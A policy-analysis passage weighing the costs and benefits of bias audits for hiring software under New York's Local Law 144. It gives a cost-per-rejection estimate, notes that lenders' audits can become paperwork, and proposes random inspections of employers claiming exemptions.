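Critics can make a good case that the burdens of these mandates outweigh the benefits. An audit takes staff time and money every year, and in New York an employer can publish a very low impact ratio and keep using the software. An employer that ignores the law avoids the expense and the legal risk of a bad result, and probably never hears from the city. A mandate could also lead a company to go back to recruiters working without software, who may be more biased and whom nobody has to audit.

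Suppose 500 employers each spend $40,000 on an annual audit, a total of $20 million. If the results lead ten of them to correct their software, and each correction prevents 500 unfair rejections a year, the cost is $4,000 per rejection prevented. Many people would think it worth spending that much to prevent someone from being unfairly rejected for a job. If only one employer makes a correction, the cost rises to $40,000 per rejection prevented, and the money might do more good if the city spent it on investigators. Nobody seems to know how many employers have changed anything because of an audit, so neither side can settle the argument with evidence from New York.

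Lenders' experience suggests that even serious supervision can produce paperwork instead of improvement. One engineer told Black and colleagues that many institutions want "a credible performance" of searching for a fairer model. Executives who have already decided to keep a model can ask for a memo justifying it, and the lender may then spend more effort on the memo than on the search.

The case against Local Law 144 in its present form is stronger than the case against testing in general. The law requires the calculation but neglects what would make it useful: checking who is covered, looking at separate jobs and requiring a response to a bad result. Much of the cost falls in the first year, because repeating the calculation is cheap once an employer keeps the necessary records. Sharing one vendor's audit among many employers would cut the cost further, but each employer would learn little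 about its own applicants from the pooled ratio.

A modest change would be to require employers that use hiring software but claim an exemption to file a short statement of how much weight they give the software. The city could then inspect 100 employers at random, including some that have published nothing. That would be enough to estimate the share breaking the law to within about 10 percentage points, without relying on applicants to complain about software they have never seen.
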